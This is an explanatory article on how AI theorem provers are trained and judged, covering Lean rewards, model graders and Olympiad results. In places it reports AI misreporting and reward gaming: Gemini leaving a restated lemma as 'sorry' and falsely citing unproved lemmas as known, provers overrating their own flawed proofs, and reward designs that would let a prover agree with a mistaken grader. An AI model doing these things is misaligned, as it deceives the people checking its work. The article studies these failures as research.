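A positive value makes the model more likely to produce that proof in future, and a negative value less likely. If one proof in a group of eight passes, it gets a value of about 2.6 and the others get about −0.4 each. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the values are all zero and the group provides no training signal. Pass-or-fail training therefore works best on theorems that the model proves some of the time.

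DeepSeek made hard theorems more manageable by splitting them into subgoals. For the earlier claim that the square of an odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8, an outline of the proof might state that (2k + 1)² = 4k(k + 1) + 1 and that k(k + 1) is even, with `sorry` in place of both proofs. Lean can check that the claim follows from these two statements. A prover can then work on each statement separately and learn from proving either one, even if the full theorem is still too hard. In DeepSeek's system, a large general-purpose model writes the outline and a smaller prover fills in the missing proofs.

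According to Hubert and colleagues, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 88.9% of miniF2F, a set of high-school contest problems, but only 5.3% of their Putnam problems. AlphaProof solved 27.9% of the same Putnam problems using two TPU-minutes per problem. AlphaProof also had far more specialized training than most research groups could afford, so these results don't cleanly compare tree search with generating whole proofs.

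Later systems mix these approaches. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5, from December 2025, is an agent that calls Lean repeatedly while it works and keeps the lemmas it has proved. Harmonic's Aristotle combines a search over Lean proofs with a language model that drafts lemmas in prose and translates them into Lean. It also has a separate solver for geometry.

Mathematicians have since used Aristotle on research papers, with mixed results. In *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), Aristotle formalized a proof that ChatGPT had drafted. The proof needed a function that sends different inputs to different outputs. The function in the draft did not do this, and Aristotle replaced it with one that did. The mathematicians noticed the gap only after the Lean proof was complete, and had to translate it back into prose to find out what had happened. But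 *LeanMarathon* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that Aristotle failed to formalize either of two other papers after tens of hours.

### Rewarding individual tactics

When Lean rejects a proof, it reports where the errors are, but a pass-or-fail reward ignores their locations. Kim and Yun used these reports to give each tactic its own reward. If the whole proof passes, every tactic gets 1. If it fails, the tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones get −0.1. The later tactics get the larger penalty because they build on a failed step.

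For example, if a proof has five tactics and the third causes an error, the first two get −0.05 and the last three get −0.1. The training program subtracts the group's average pass rate from each number and adds the result to the usual GRPO value for the whole proof, but only at each tactic's first token, which is usually its name, such as `intro` or `apply`. If every proof in the group fails, GRPO alone would give every token zero, but here the valid tactics still get a smaller penalty than the others.

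Valid tactics in a failed proof get a penalty rather than a bonus because Lean can check whether a step is legal, but not whether it is useful. If every legal step earned a bonus, a prover could collect bonuses by rearranging an equation back and forth.

Kim and Yun tested the method on a model with 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 training samples. They counted a miniF2F problem as solved if at least one of 64 attempts passed. The model solved 56.7% of the problems before this training and 59.2% after. Training on the pass-or-fail reward alone added 1.2 percentage points instead of 2.5, and training on the tactic rewards alone added almost nothing. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, training on both rewards made no difference with 64 attempts (19.1% before and 19.0% after) but helped slightly with 32.

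The gains are small, and it isn't clear that they come from knowing where the error is. When Kim and Yun gave every tactic in a failed proof the same penalty, the model still solved 58.7% of miniF2F, and with 32 attempts it did slightly better than under the main method. Part of the benefit may come from putting extra weight on the first token of each tactic. Giving tactics separate penalties did seem to help on ProofNet. The results may not carry over to much stronger provers such as AlphaProof, which solved 99.6% of a corrected miniF2F at its largest budget.

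A time limit on Lean's check can also cause false rejections during training. Kim and Yun gave Lean 15 seconds to check each proof, and a correct proof that took longer earned no reward. A limit of 5 seconds gave the worst results because it rejected too many proofs. However, limits of 10 and 15 seconds sometimes worked better than 30, perhaps because they pushed the model towards shorter proofs.

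To reward useful steps, developers need an estimate of progress, which Lean doesn't provide. AlphaProof's network learns one from the lengths of past proofs. In *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small language model on about 1,800 examples scored by experts. The model rates a proposed step from 1 to 5 for sound logic, fit with the current Lean state, and clarity. Ji and colleagues want these scores to help choose which steps to try first, and they leave proof checking to Lean. If the scores were used as rewards, the prover would be training on the model's ratings, including the mistaken ones.

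### AlphaProof Nexus

In May 2026, DeepMind reported results on open research problems from AlphaProof Nexus, a system that relies much less on a specially trained prover (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*). In its basic version, Gemini 3.1 Pro edits a Lean file, Lean reports any errors, and Gemini tries again. If the proof has gaps at the end of a session, Gemini leaves notes in the file for the next session. Lean's verdict guides the search but doesn't change Gemini's parameters.

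The full version adds AlphaProof as a tool for proving individual lemmas, and a shared collection of unfinished proofs that Gemini can build on. The system has to pick the most promising of these, and Lean's verdict can't help because none of them is complete. A cheaper Gemini model therefore compares them for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and a rating system like the one used in chess turns the comparisons into scores. This model grader influences where the system searches, but the search succeeds only when Lean accepts a complete proof.

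One problem it solved shows how the parts work together. The problem concerns the sums formed by adding a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 to a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. Mathematicians had asked since 1996 whether these sums have positive lower density, which roughly means that their share of the whole numbers never falls towards zero. In the run that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe, Gemini answered no and split the proof into lemmas. AlphaProof proved all but one. Gemini broke that one into three simpler lemmas, and AlphaProof then finished the proof.

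The full version attempted 353 Lean statements of open problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, and it proved nine. The headline figure of nine Erdős problems is slightly overstated, because the nine statements fall under seven problem numbers and two are variants of the main problem, including one that Erdős never posed. The result is still substantial, since two of the questions had been open for 56 years. After each success, experts confirmed that the Lean statement matched the original question.

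Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran the system on 492 conjectures from the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Gemini translated the conjectures into Lean, and the system first had to prove that each translated definition gave the right opening terms of the sequence. It proved 44 conjectures that people judged to be correctly translated and not already proved.

Each Erdős problem solved cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the money spent on the 344 statements where the system failed. In many of the failures, Gemini put the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and left `sorry` as its proof. Instructions not to do this didn't prevent it. Gemini also mislabeled some unproved lemmas as known results in the literature. A hurried reader might have accepted either kind of incomplete proof, but neither could pass Lean's final check.

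Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried simpler systems on the nine problems that the full version had solved. The basic version, which ran without AlphaProof, also solved all nine, but it cost two to five times as much as the full version on two of the problems they plotted. AlphaProof on its own solved none, and neither did the basic version with smaller Gemini models. The choice of problems favoured the full version, which makes the basic version's result more impressive. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute that result to both stronger language models and feedback from Lean. They had chosen the full version for the large run because, when they planned it, simple loops like the basic version were still doing poorly on competition problems.

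## How is a prover trained on a language model's verdict?

DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, writes informal proofs, so Lean can't supply the reward. Shao and colleagues instead trained a language model to grade proofs, trained a prover on its grades, and then used the prover's new proofs to improve the grader.

### Training the grader

Training the grader first required proofs with reliable scores. Shao and colleagues took problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had an earlier DeepSeek model write the proofs. That model tended to write short proofs with many mistakes, so they prompted it to revise its work over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored each proof in a random sample as 0, 0.5 or 1.

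Under one of the marking rules, a proof that relies on a result from a paper can't get full marks unless it also proves that result. Without this rule, a prover could skip the hardest step by calling it well known, as Gemini sometimes did in AlphaProof Nexus.

If the expert gave a proof the score s and the grader gives it s′, the grader's reward in training is

$$R_{\text{format}}\cdot\big(1-|s'-s|\big)$$

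R_format is 1 if the grader's answer follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. If the expert scored a proof 0, the grader earns 1 for scoring it 0, 0.5 for scoring it 0.5, and 0 for scoring it 1. A minor weakness is that a grader that gave every proof 0.5 would always earn at least half the maximum. A more serious weakness is that the reward doesn't depend on the grader's reasons for its score.

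### Checking the grader's reasons

A grader can reach the right verdict for bad reasons. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example from a model not specially trained to grade. The problem was to count the triples of numbers from 1 to 5 with a certain divisibility property. The right answer is 48, but the solution gave 54. The grader marked the solution incorrect, then calculated 54 itself in its explanation and concluded that the solution was right. A reward based on the verdict alone would count this as a success.

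Shao and colleagues addressed the problem with meta-verification, which means grading the grader's analysis. Experts scored a set of analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the faults were real and whether they justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these scores. The grader's reward then became

$$R_{\text{format}}\cdot\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

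where R_meta is the meta-verifier's score for the analysis. Because the terms multiply, a grader that gives the right score but invents the fault now earns nothing if the meta-verifier notices.

The average quality score of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for validation, while the grader scored the proofs themselves as accurately as before. Meta-verification therefore seems to have improved the grader's explanations without improving its verdicts. The improvement in explanations may be smaller than it looks, because the meta-verifier that measured their quality also supplied the training reward. Good explanations are still useful, because the prover relies on them when it revises a proof.

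*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a variant in which the meta-verifier rewards a grader for agreeing with an expert's judgment of the same proof. An expert's judgment is a firmer basis for the reward than a model's opinion about whether a fault is real, but experts must judge the training proofs.

### Rewarding the prover

The simplest reward for a prover is the grader's score for its proof. Shao and colleagues also wanted the prover to assess its own proofs, because hard problems often take several revisions. When they prompted it to write and assess a proof in the same answer, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the grader could easily find faults.

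They therefore gave part of the reward for accurate self-assessment. The prover writes a proof, lists any faults that remain, and gives the proof a score s′. The grader gives the proof a score s, and also checks the self-assessment, which produces R_meta. The total reward is

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\cdot\big(0.76\,s+0.24\,R_Z\big),\qquad R_Z=\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

A prover might try to prove the earlier claim, that the square of an odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8, by writing only that (2k + 1)² = 4k(k + 1) + 1, without explaining why 4k(k + 1) is a multiple of 8. The grader might give this proof 0.5 for omitting a detail. If the prover points out the gap and also gives its proof 0.5, the proof contributes 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.38 and the self-assessment contributes 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.24, for a total of 0.62. The table compares this with other imaginary answers, all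 in the required format.

| The prover's answer | Grader's score s | Prover's score s′ | R_meta | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three examples, presented as a proof | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three examples, with an admission that they prove nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Proof with the gap, presented as complete | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Proof with the gap, which the prover names | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
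| Complete proof, correctly assessed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

DeepSeek trained with GRPO, which favours answers that score above their group's average. If these five answers made up a group, their average reward would be about 0.45, so training would favour both the complete proof and the incomplete one with the accurate self-assessment. A pass-or-fail reward would treat the first four answers alike. Partial credit therefore reduces the sparse-reward problem by giving the prover something to learn from on problems it can't yet solve.

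The prompt includes the marking rules so that the prover can find and fix faults before it answers. It also includes a warning that the prover can't cheat and that "we will know" if it does. But the formula rewards a self-assessment for matching the grader's score, so when the grader misses an error, the prover can earn more by agreeing with the grader than by reporting the error. Suppose a proof contains such an error and s is 1. A prover that declares the proof perfect can earn 1. If it reports the error and gives itself 0, then R_Z is 0 and it earns only 0.76.

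### Labeling harder proofs without experts

As the prover improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to find. The grader needs new examples of them, but the experts need more and more time to score each proof. Shao and colleagues therefore developed an automatic way to label new proofs:

1. The grader analyses the same proof many times.
2. If an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks the analysis several times, and a majority of those checks decides whether it is valid.
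3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If the process finds no real fault, the proof gets 1. In any other case, the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

For example, suppose that six of eight analyses find no error, while two give the proof 0 because of the same false inequality. A majority vote would pass the proof. If the meta-verifier confirms both objections and the threshold is two, the proof gets 0 instead. Training on this label can teach the grader to detect in a single analysis an error it previously detected only a quarter of the time.

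This procedure replaced expert labeling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks, but give no rate of agreement.

### When finding a fault is easier than writing a proof

The whole loop depends on the idea that finding a fault is easier than writing a proof, because the writer has to get every step right and a critic needs to find only one wrong step. A model might therefore be able to grade proofs it could not have written. Checking a fault that someone else has pointed out is easier still, which is why the meta-verifier can help correct the grader.

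However, passing a proof is harder than refuting one, because a grader may find no fault in a flawed proof. Repeated grading helps if the grader detects the fault some of the time. If each independent reading has a 10% chance of detecting it, eight readings will all miss it 43% of the time, but 64 will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. If the grader never detects that kind of fault, 64 readings are no better than one. The automatic procedure would then label the proof 1, and that label would train the grader to keep accepting the same mistake.

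A grader is more likely to have such a blind spot if it resembles the prover. DeepSeek's prover and grader are closely related because the prover starts each round of training as a copy of the grader. From the second round on, the grader starts from a model that combines proving and grading skills.

*QED* (2026) reports this difficulty with QED, a system in which several AI agents work on research problems. At first, the same model wrote and checked proofs in separate calls, so that the checker couldn't see the prover's reasoning. The checker still often missed subtle flaws, and the developers switched to a more independent one. This is an informal observation from building the system, not a controlled comparison.

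*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case, a wrong proof from a practice run of the informal prover that Nvidia entered in the 2026 Olympiad. The proof depended on an invalid claim about symmetry, and an explicit counterexample refuted its answer. Three versions of Nvidia's model graded the proof eight times each and gave it full marks all 24 times. A separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 0.

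A jury of models from other companies can also share a blind spot with Nvidia's graders. Both estimated the system's total at the 2026 Olympiad as about 32 points, while the official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, and Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a shared blind spot in model grading. A two-point difference on two problems is weak evidence for a general pattern, but it shows that a second opinion from a different model isn't always enough.

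Labels that don't come from a language model might help more. *LeanPRM* (2026) proposes using Lean to supervise a model that checks the steps of informal proofs. The model still has to judge prose on its own, but its training labels no longer depend entirely on another model's verdicts.

### DeepSeek's results and what they cost

Mathematical experts, rather than the competitions' own graders, scored DeepSeekMath-V2's competition proofs:

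- On the 2025 IMO, it solved five of the six problems, for 83.3% of the points. This is the equivalent of 35 out of 42, a gold-medal score.
- On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO), it solved four problems and got partial credit on a fifth, for 73.8% of the points. This was also a gold-medal score.
- On the 2024 Putnam, it solved eleven of the twelve problems and made minor errors on the other. It scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90.

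These results came from the search described earlier. In every round after the first, the system takes the 64 best proofs and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that report faults. It then writes a revised proof for each pair, or 512 new proofs per round. If it grades each proof 64 times, 16 rounds produce about 8,000 proofs and more than half a million gradings for one problem. Most problems may have needed far fewer, since the search can stop early.

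The proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 gradings. On the other problems, the prover usually identified real faults in its own work. This is good evidence that DeepSeek's grader can recognize correct solutions to competition problems, even after a search that selects for high grades. But the three contests had only 24 problems, and the experts confirmed full solutions to 20 of them, so the results can't show how often the grader would approve a wrong proof for a harder problem.

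Some of DeepSeek's other comparisons are less convincing. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category on 91 problems that DeepSeek collected, but DeepSeek's own grader marked all the proofs, which gives an advantage to a prover trained to satisfy it. Experts marked the model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, however, a set of 60 problems that Google DeepMind researchers compiled. DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored Google's 2025 Olympiad model on the easier half and was competitive with it on the harder half.

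*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which describes a smaller model that uses DeepSeek's search procedure, reports a check of the grading on the harder half. Another DeepSeek model graded DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs 64 times, and the average score was 11.9 points higher than the score from human experts.

### What OpenAI and Google disclosed

Four months before DeepSeek published its method, OpenAI and Google each announced informal provers with gold-medal scores on the 2025 IMO. They disclosed much less than DeepSeek did about the training.

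Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's project, wrote that grading proofs of several pages required going beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards". In his announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, he credited advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation at test time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), his colleague Jerry Tworek said that the model had received very little Olympiad-specific work and came from the same reinforcement learning system as OpenAI's other announcements that week, including a general-purpose agent.

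Wei and two colleagues gave a longer account in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. They chose prose over Lean because they wanted methods that would work outside mathematics. The system ran several agents in parallel, but Noam Brown said they probably couldn't go into much detail about how. The team read many of the model's proofs during testing and hired former Olympiad medalists to grade the final ones.

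None of this explains what calculated the rewards in training. A model grader would fit Wei's description, but so would other methods, including scores from people. The team was pleased that the model gave "no answer" on Problem 6 instead of inventing a proof. DeepSeek's self-assessment reward could encourage that behaviour, but OpenAI didn't explain how its model learned it.

Google's account has similar gaps. Luong and Lockhart (2025) say in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google used "novel reinforcement learning techniques" and additional data on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. Gemini also had access to a collection of high-quality solutions, general hints about Olympiad problems, and a method for exploring several solutions in parallel.

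According to Ars Technica's *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad*, Luong said Google's new training used higher-quality solutions with the full argument written out. The Decoder reports that Vinay Ramasesh, another Google DeepMind researcher, said a version without the Olympiad problems or instructions reached the same score. This suggests the hints and the collection of solutions weren't essential.

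Luong and Lockhart thank about 50 experts for "data and evaluations". They don't say whether the experts' scores trained a model grader, served directly as rewards, or only measured progress. The IMO confirmed that the submitted solutions were correct, but its review didn't cover the system that produced them.

### Self-verifying provers in 2026

By 2026, several groups had published methods in enough detail for others to study. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) complained in *QED-Nano* that the gold-medal systems' training was largely undisclosed. They also found DeepSeek's method hard to reproduce because the company had not released its training data or reward functions, and the method needed human judgments at several stages.

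Their own prover has only 4 billion parameters. They collected about 5,000 Olympiad-style problems, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each. In one scheme, a proof can earn 4 of the 7 points for showing that a sequence stays bounded and 2 more for showing that it eventually repeats. The scheme also lists arguments that earn nothing. During training, the open model GPT-OSS-20B used these schemes to score the prover's proofs, and the scores became the rewards.

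A marking scheme makes grading easier because it identifies the important steps. Qu and colleagues could therefore use a fairly small grader, which was faster than a model with 120 billion parameters and performed almost as well. However, a scheme may undervalue a correct proof that takes an unexpected route. It also has to be written before training, and nobody can write a reliable one for an unsolved problem.

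QED-Nano scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench when it answered directly and 57% when it worked in stages, using up to 2 million tokens per problem. After each stage, it summarized its progress and continued from the summary. Qu and colleagues had included the same cycle in training, which made the prover better at using the extra tokens.

*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeekMath-V2 to grade proofs by SU-01, a prover with 30 billion parameters. SU-01 first trained on problems whose answers a program could check, which made the reward easy to compute and fairly reliable. It then trained on whole proofs, each of which DeepSeekMath-V2 marked as acceptable or not.

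This second stage gave no partial credit, so SU-01 needed other ways to learn from hard problems. When fewer than half of the attempts at a problem passed, the training program gave SU-01 its failed attempts as new exercises, asking it to find the errors and write a corrected proof. The program also saved rare successes on hard problems so that SU-01 could train on them again. To stop SU-01 from earning rewards through strange formatting, the program replaced badly formed or very repetitive answers before the grader saw them.

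SU-01 reached 35 points on the 2025 IMO when it could check and revise its proofs repeatedly. Its direct answers were only good enough for a bronze medal, so the extra computation accounted for much of its success.

Moshkov and colleagues kept most of DeepSeek's reward for their prover but removed the part for self-assessment, which changes the weights in the formula above from 0.76 and 0.24 to 1 and 0. They trained this version on 9,597 problems that the original model solved in one to three of four attempts. A second version learned by imitation from about 415,000 examples, more than half of which showed how to grade a proof. Another 52,000 showed how to check a grader's analysis.

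The first version became a stricter grader even without the self-assessment reward. In a later test, it accepted 12% of the proofs that the outside jury considered wrong, compared with 32% for the original model. But it also rejected 64% of the correct proofs, compared with 23% for the original. Moshkov and colleagues don't compare it with a version trained on DeepSeek's full reward, so it isn't clear whether the self-assessment part would have helped.

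The competition system used both new versions as graders and accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 of their gradings. This rule rejected 81% of correct proofs in the same test. That is tolerable during a search, because a rejected proof can still be revised, or submitted if no better one is found. The rule would be a poor reward in training, because most correct proofs would receive no reward. The full competition run used about 4,800 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips and generated 2.3 billion tokens for six problems.

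All three projects relied on DeepSeek's models. QED-Nano began by imitating 7,500 of DeepSeekMath-V2's responses, including some with incorrect proofs, and SU-01 trained on DeepSeekMath-V2's verdicts. Nvidia used another DeepSeek model to select training problems and a third to write examples for its prover to imitate. If DeepSeek's models consistently overlook a mistake, provers from several laboratories could therefore learn to make it, and agreement between those provers would be weaker evidence than it seems.

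## What did the Olympiad results of 2025 and 2026 show?

In July 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Harmonic and ByteDance each reported that its AI system had solved five of the six problems at that year's IMO. OpenAI's and Google's systems wrote informal proofs, while Harmonic's Aristotle and ByteDance's Seed-Prover wrote most of theirs in Lean. All four worked on the same new problems, but under different conditions and with different judges.

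| System | Form of the proofs | Judge | Time | Who wrote the formal statements | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's unreleased model | Informal | Three former IMO medalists hired by OpenAI | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | None needed | 35 out of 42 |
| Gemini Deep Think | Informal | Official IMO coordinators | Within the 4.5-hour limit | None needed | 35 out of 42 |
| Aristotle | Lean, plus a geometry program | Lean and the geometry program | Days | People | 5 of 6 problems |
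| Seed-Prover | Lean, plus a geometry program | Lean and the geometry program | 2 seconds for geometry, days for the hardest problems | People | 5 of 6 problems, or 4 by another account |

### Who judged the proofs

Google's result had the strongest human check. IMO coordinators graded Gemini's proofs by the same criteria they use to mark the students' work. Luong and Lockhart quote the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who confirmed the 35 points and said the graders found most of the solutions easy to follow.

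OpenAI arranged its own grading. In an announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said that the three medalists marked each proof independently and settled on a score only when they all agreed. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that the model worked without the internet or mathematical software, and that only 26 of the 630 students scored higher. The organizers had asked AI companies to wait until 28 July to announce their results, but OpenAI announced its result earlier, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*.

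OpenAI posted the proofs online, where any mathematician could look for mistakes that graders paid by the company might have let pass. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, concluded in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that OpenAI's and Google's models had each solved the five problems with no logical gaps.

People translated the problems into Lean for the two formal systems. Harmonic's paper *Aristotle* (2025) says that people formalized nothing else and that Aristotle translated its own lemmas. Both systems handled the geometry problem with separate programs, which derive new facts about a diagram from a fixed set of rules. The verdict on that problem therefore depended on those programs, not on Lean's kernel.

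ByteDance's paper *Seed-Prover* (2025) claims that its system solved five problems, but the mathematician Emily Riehl credited the company with only four, a silver-medal result, in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. The counts may differ because Seed-Prover proved the fifth problem after the contest deadline, which doesn't affect whether Lean accepts the proof. Problems 3 and 4 required its most compute-intensive search, in which it proposes thousands of conjectures and spends days trying to prove or disprove them.

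### Seven points or none

Each IMO problem is worth 7 points. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, vEnhance (2025), a coordinator at both contests, explains that the organizers set a marking scheme for each problem before the exam, assigning points to typical kinds of progress. The coordinators then agree on each student's score with the leader of the student's team. A complete proof gets 7, and one with a small slip might get 6. On some problems, finding the right answer without proving it earns a point.

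*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* says that a clean proof along the expected lines is quick to grade. If a proof is messy or unusual, the coordinators have to work out whether it is valid and how many points to deduct for each gap. The same post calls the style of OpenAI's proofs weird. Epoch AI reproduces a passage from them that contains the complete sentence "So cannot." It found the passage's logic perfectly human-like despite the phrasing.

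Lean has no equivalent of a 6 out of 7, since a proof that omits one small case fails. A prover could find the right strategy, prove nine of the ten lemmas it needs, and get the same verdict as a prover that wrote nothing useful. Lean can confirm the nine lemmas, but a person would have to compare them with the marking scheme to decide how many points they deserve. Any score of 35 given to Aristotle comes from multiplying five problems by 7, not from a coordinator's marking.

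An informal draft behind Aristotle's solution to Problem 4, which concerns infinite sequences of positive integers, contains a mistake that a human grader and Lean might treat differently. The draft used "decreasing" for sequences that fall at every step, sequences that never rise, and sequences that fall at least once. It then argued that a strictly decreasing sequence must eventually become constant, which is impossible by definition. A human grader might have taken off a point or overlooked the mistake, because the main idea was sound. In Lean the three meanings require three different statements, and Aristotle repaired the argument while formalizing it.

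### The problem that defeated every system

None of the four systems solved Problem 6, which was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. The best arrangement needs far fewer tiles than the obvious guess of 4,048. Epoch AI inferred from the published scores that no language model had found the right answer.

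We can't infer from this failure which route is better, because a prover without the right answer has no correct proof to submit, whether a coordinator or Lean judges it. The routes could differ in what a prover submits when it fails, since an informal prover can write a plausible wrong proof that might pass, but OpenAI's model gave no answer.

The other problems couldn't separate the systems either, because they were too easy. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates Olympiad problems on a difficulty scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". He rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25, and Problem 6 at 50. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, and an earlier version of Gemini Deep Think had solved one rated 30 in an American contest. Epoch AI therefore thought the gold medals showed better reliability more than new ability. OpenAI's and Google's models had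 only one submission per problem, with no outside judge to tell them whether a proof was good enough.

Both kinds of prover had trouble with Problem 1, which was the easiest for people. It involves straight lines through a triangular arrangement of points. Chen's solution reduces the general problem to a small case in one sentence, because a person can see that removing one side of the triangle leaves a smaller triangle. OpenAI's and Google's models needed paragraphs of algebra for the same step. Aristotle also avoided the geometry, using an argument about permutations. A typical solution uses the fact that a line crosses at most two sides of a triangle, which is obvious in a picture but awkward to prove in Lean.

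### What the organizers could not confirm

Dolinar said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power the companies used and whether people had helped. The Sizzle, an Australian technology newsletter, reports that the contest's hosts directed it to the statement containing this remark.

These doubts weaken the claim that a particular model solved the problems unaided, though the proofs are equally correct whoever wrote them. The coordinator who found OpenAI's style weird also wanted to see the exact prompts, because a small hint can make a problem much easier. If the prompt for Problem 4 contained the number 6, for example, the coordinator would call it cheating. Lean can't rule out such help either, since it would accept a proof in which a person had written the crucial lemma.

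Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons between AI systems, or between AI systems and contestants, when each company chooses its own test conditions. Riehl objected to systems that write many solutions and submit the one they rate highest. She compared this to letting several students work separately and then hand in only their best solution.

MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, gave publicly available models the same problems under shared conditions. *MathArena* (2025) reports that they scored below 40%, even though each model could write 32 solutions and pick one through a knockout tournament that it judged itself. Riehl wrote that no public model produced a completely correct solution, but Epoch AI says that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's best public model at the time, solved Problem 3 in one of four tries. Epoch AI's account is probably more reliable because it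 is more specific.

MathArena's marks may not match official ones. Joseph Myers, who had judged AlphaProof's proofs in 2024, pointed out before the 2025 contest that the IMO's marking schemes aren't public. He thought a proper comparison with students required official coordinators to mark the AI systems' work too.

Public models may have fallen short of gold medals as much because of how people used them as because of the models' own limits. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 can each reach gold-medal performance without further training. Their program has a model write a proof, look for errors and revise it. When Epoch AI discussed an early version of this result in August 2025, nobody had independently verified it.

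### AxiomProver at the Putnam

On 6 December 2025 the start-up Axiom Math unofficially tested AxiomProver, which writes Lean proofs, on that year's Putnam exam. An official proctor gave the company each half of the exam once that half had begun. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver Solves All Problems at Putnam 2025* (2026) reports that the system solved eight of the twelve problems before the exam ended and the other four over the following days.

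Lean checked the proofs. Gavin Zhao (2026), in *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, notes that Axiom also claimed to have verified them with SafeVerify, the early checking program described above. Axiom published the files, so anyone can repeat the check, which makes the mathematics easier to trust than a score from the company's own graders. The times are harder to verify because Lean doesn't record when or how someone found a proof.

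Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that AxiomProver translates prose problems into Lean itself. If it also wrote the Lean statements for the Putnam problems, a person still has to compare each one with the exam paper before counting the problem as solved.

Proofs in Lean can be long because every step must be written out. The repository *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists a proof of Problem A3 with 1,333 lines and 78 theorems. AxiomProver took 165 minutes and used 8 million tokens to produce it. The system also solved a problem about the centre of a circle without the kind of geometry program that Aristotle and Seed-Prover had used five months earlier.

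### Perfect scores in 2026

At the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, two Chinese companies reported the first perfect scores by AI systems: Huawei, with a system called Celia, and Xiaohongshu, which owns the social network RedNote. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) describes Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, as the lightest of a family of three. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026).

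Companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to return their solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human help and that the IMO's organizers graded the solutions. If so, official graders marked these solutions, as they did Google's in 2025. But Dolinar publicly confirmed Google's score, whereas the perfect scores come from the companies' announcements. Official grading can make a difference, since Nvidia's entry that year received a lower score from the official graders than from Nvidia's own.

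The investor Deedy Das also tested four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) says that agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the grading, so these scores are much weaker evidence than official marks, especially for Anthropic's model.

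Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* reports another unofficial test, in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored only 35 points, with 4 out of 7 on Problem 2 and 3 out of 7 on Problem 6. The model may have written worse proofs in that test, or Das's graders may have missed mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got all 42 points in Cline's test for about $3 of computing, so a perfect score from a public model is at least plausible.

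### What a contest can show

An IMO has only six problems, so one good contest can't establish that a prover is reliable. A prover whose submitted proofs are correct just 55% of the time would still get five out of five right about 5% of the time. Several companies' success on the same five problems is weaker evidence than success on different ones, because all the systems benefit if the problems happen to suit them.

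Contestants also know that every problem has a solution that a strong student could find in a few hours. Graders start with a model solution and a marking scheme. Research proofs come without these, so a grader who does well at the Olympiad may do worse on research.

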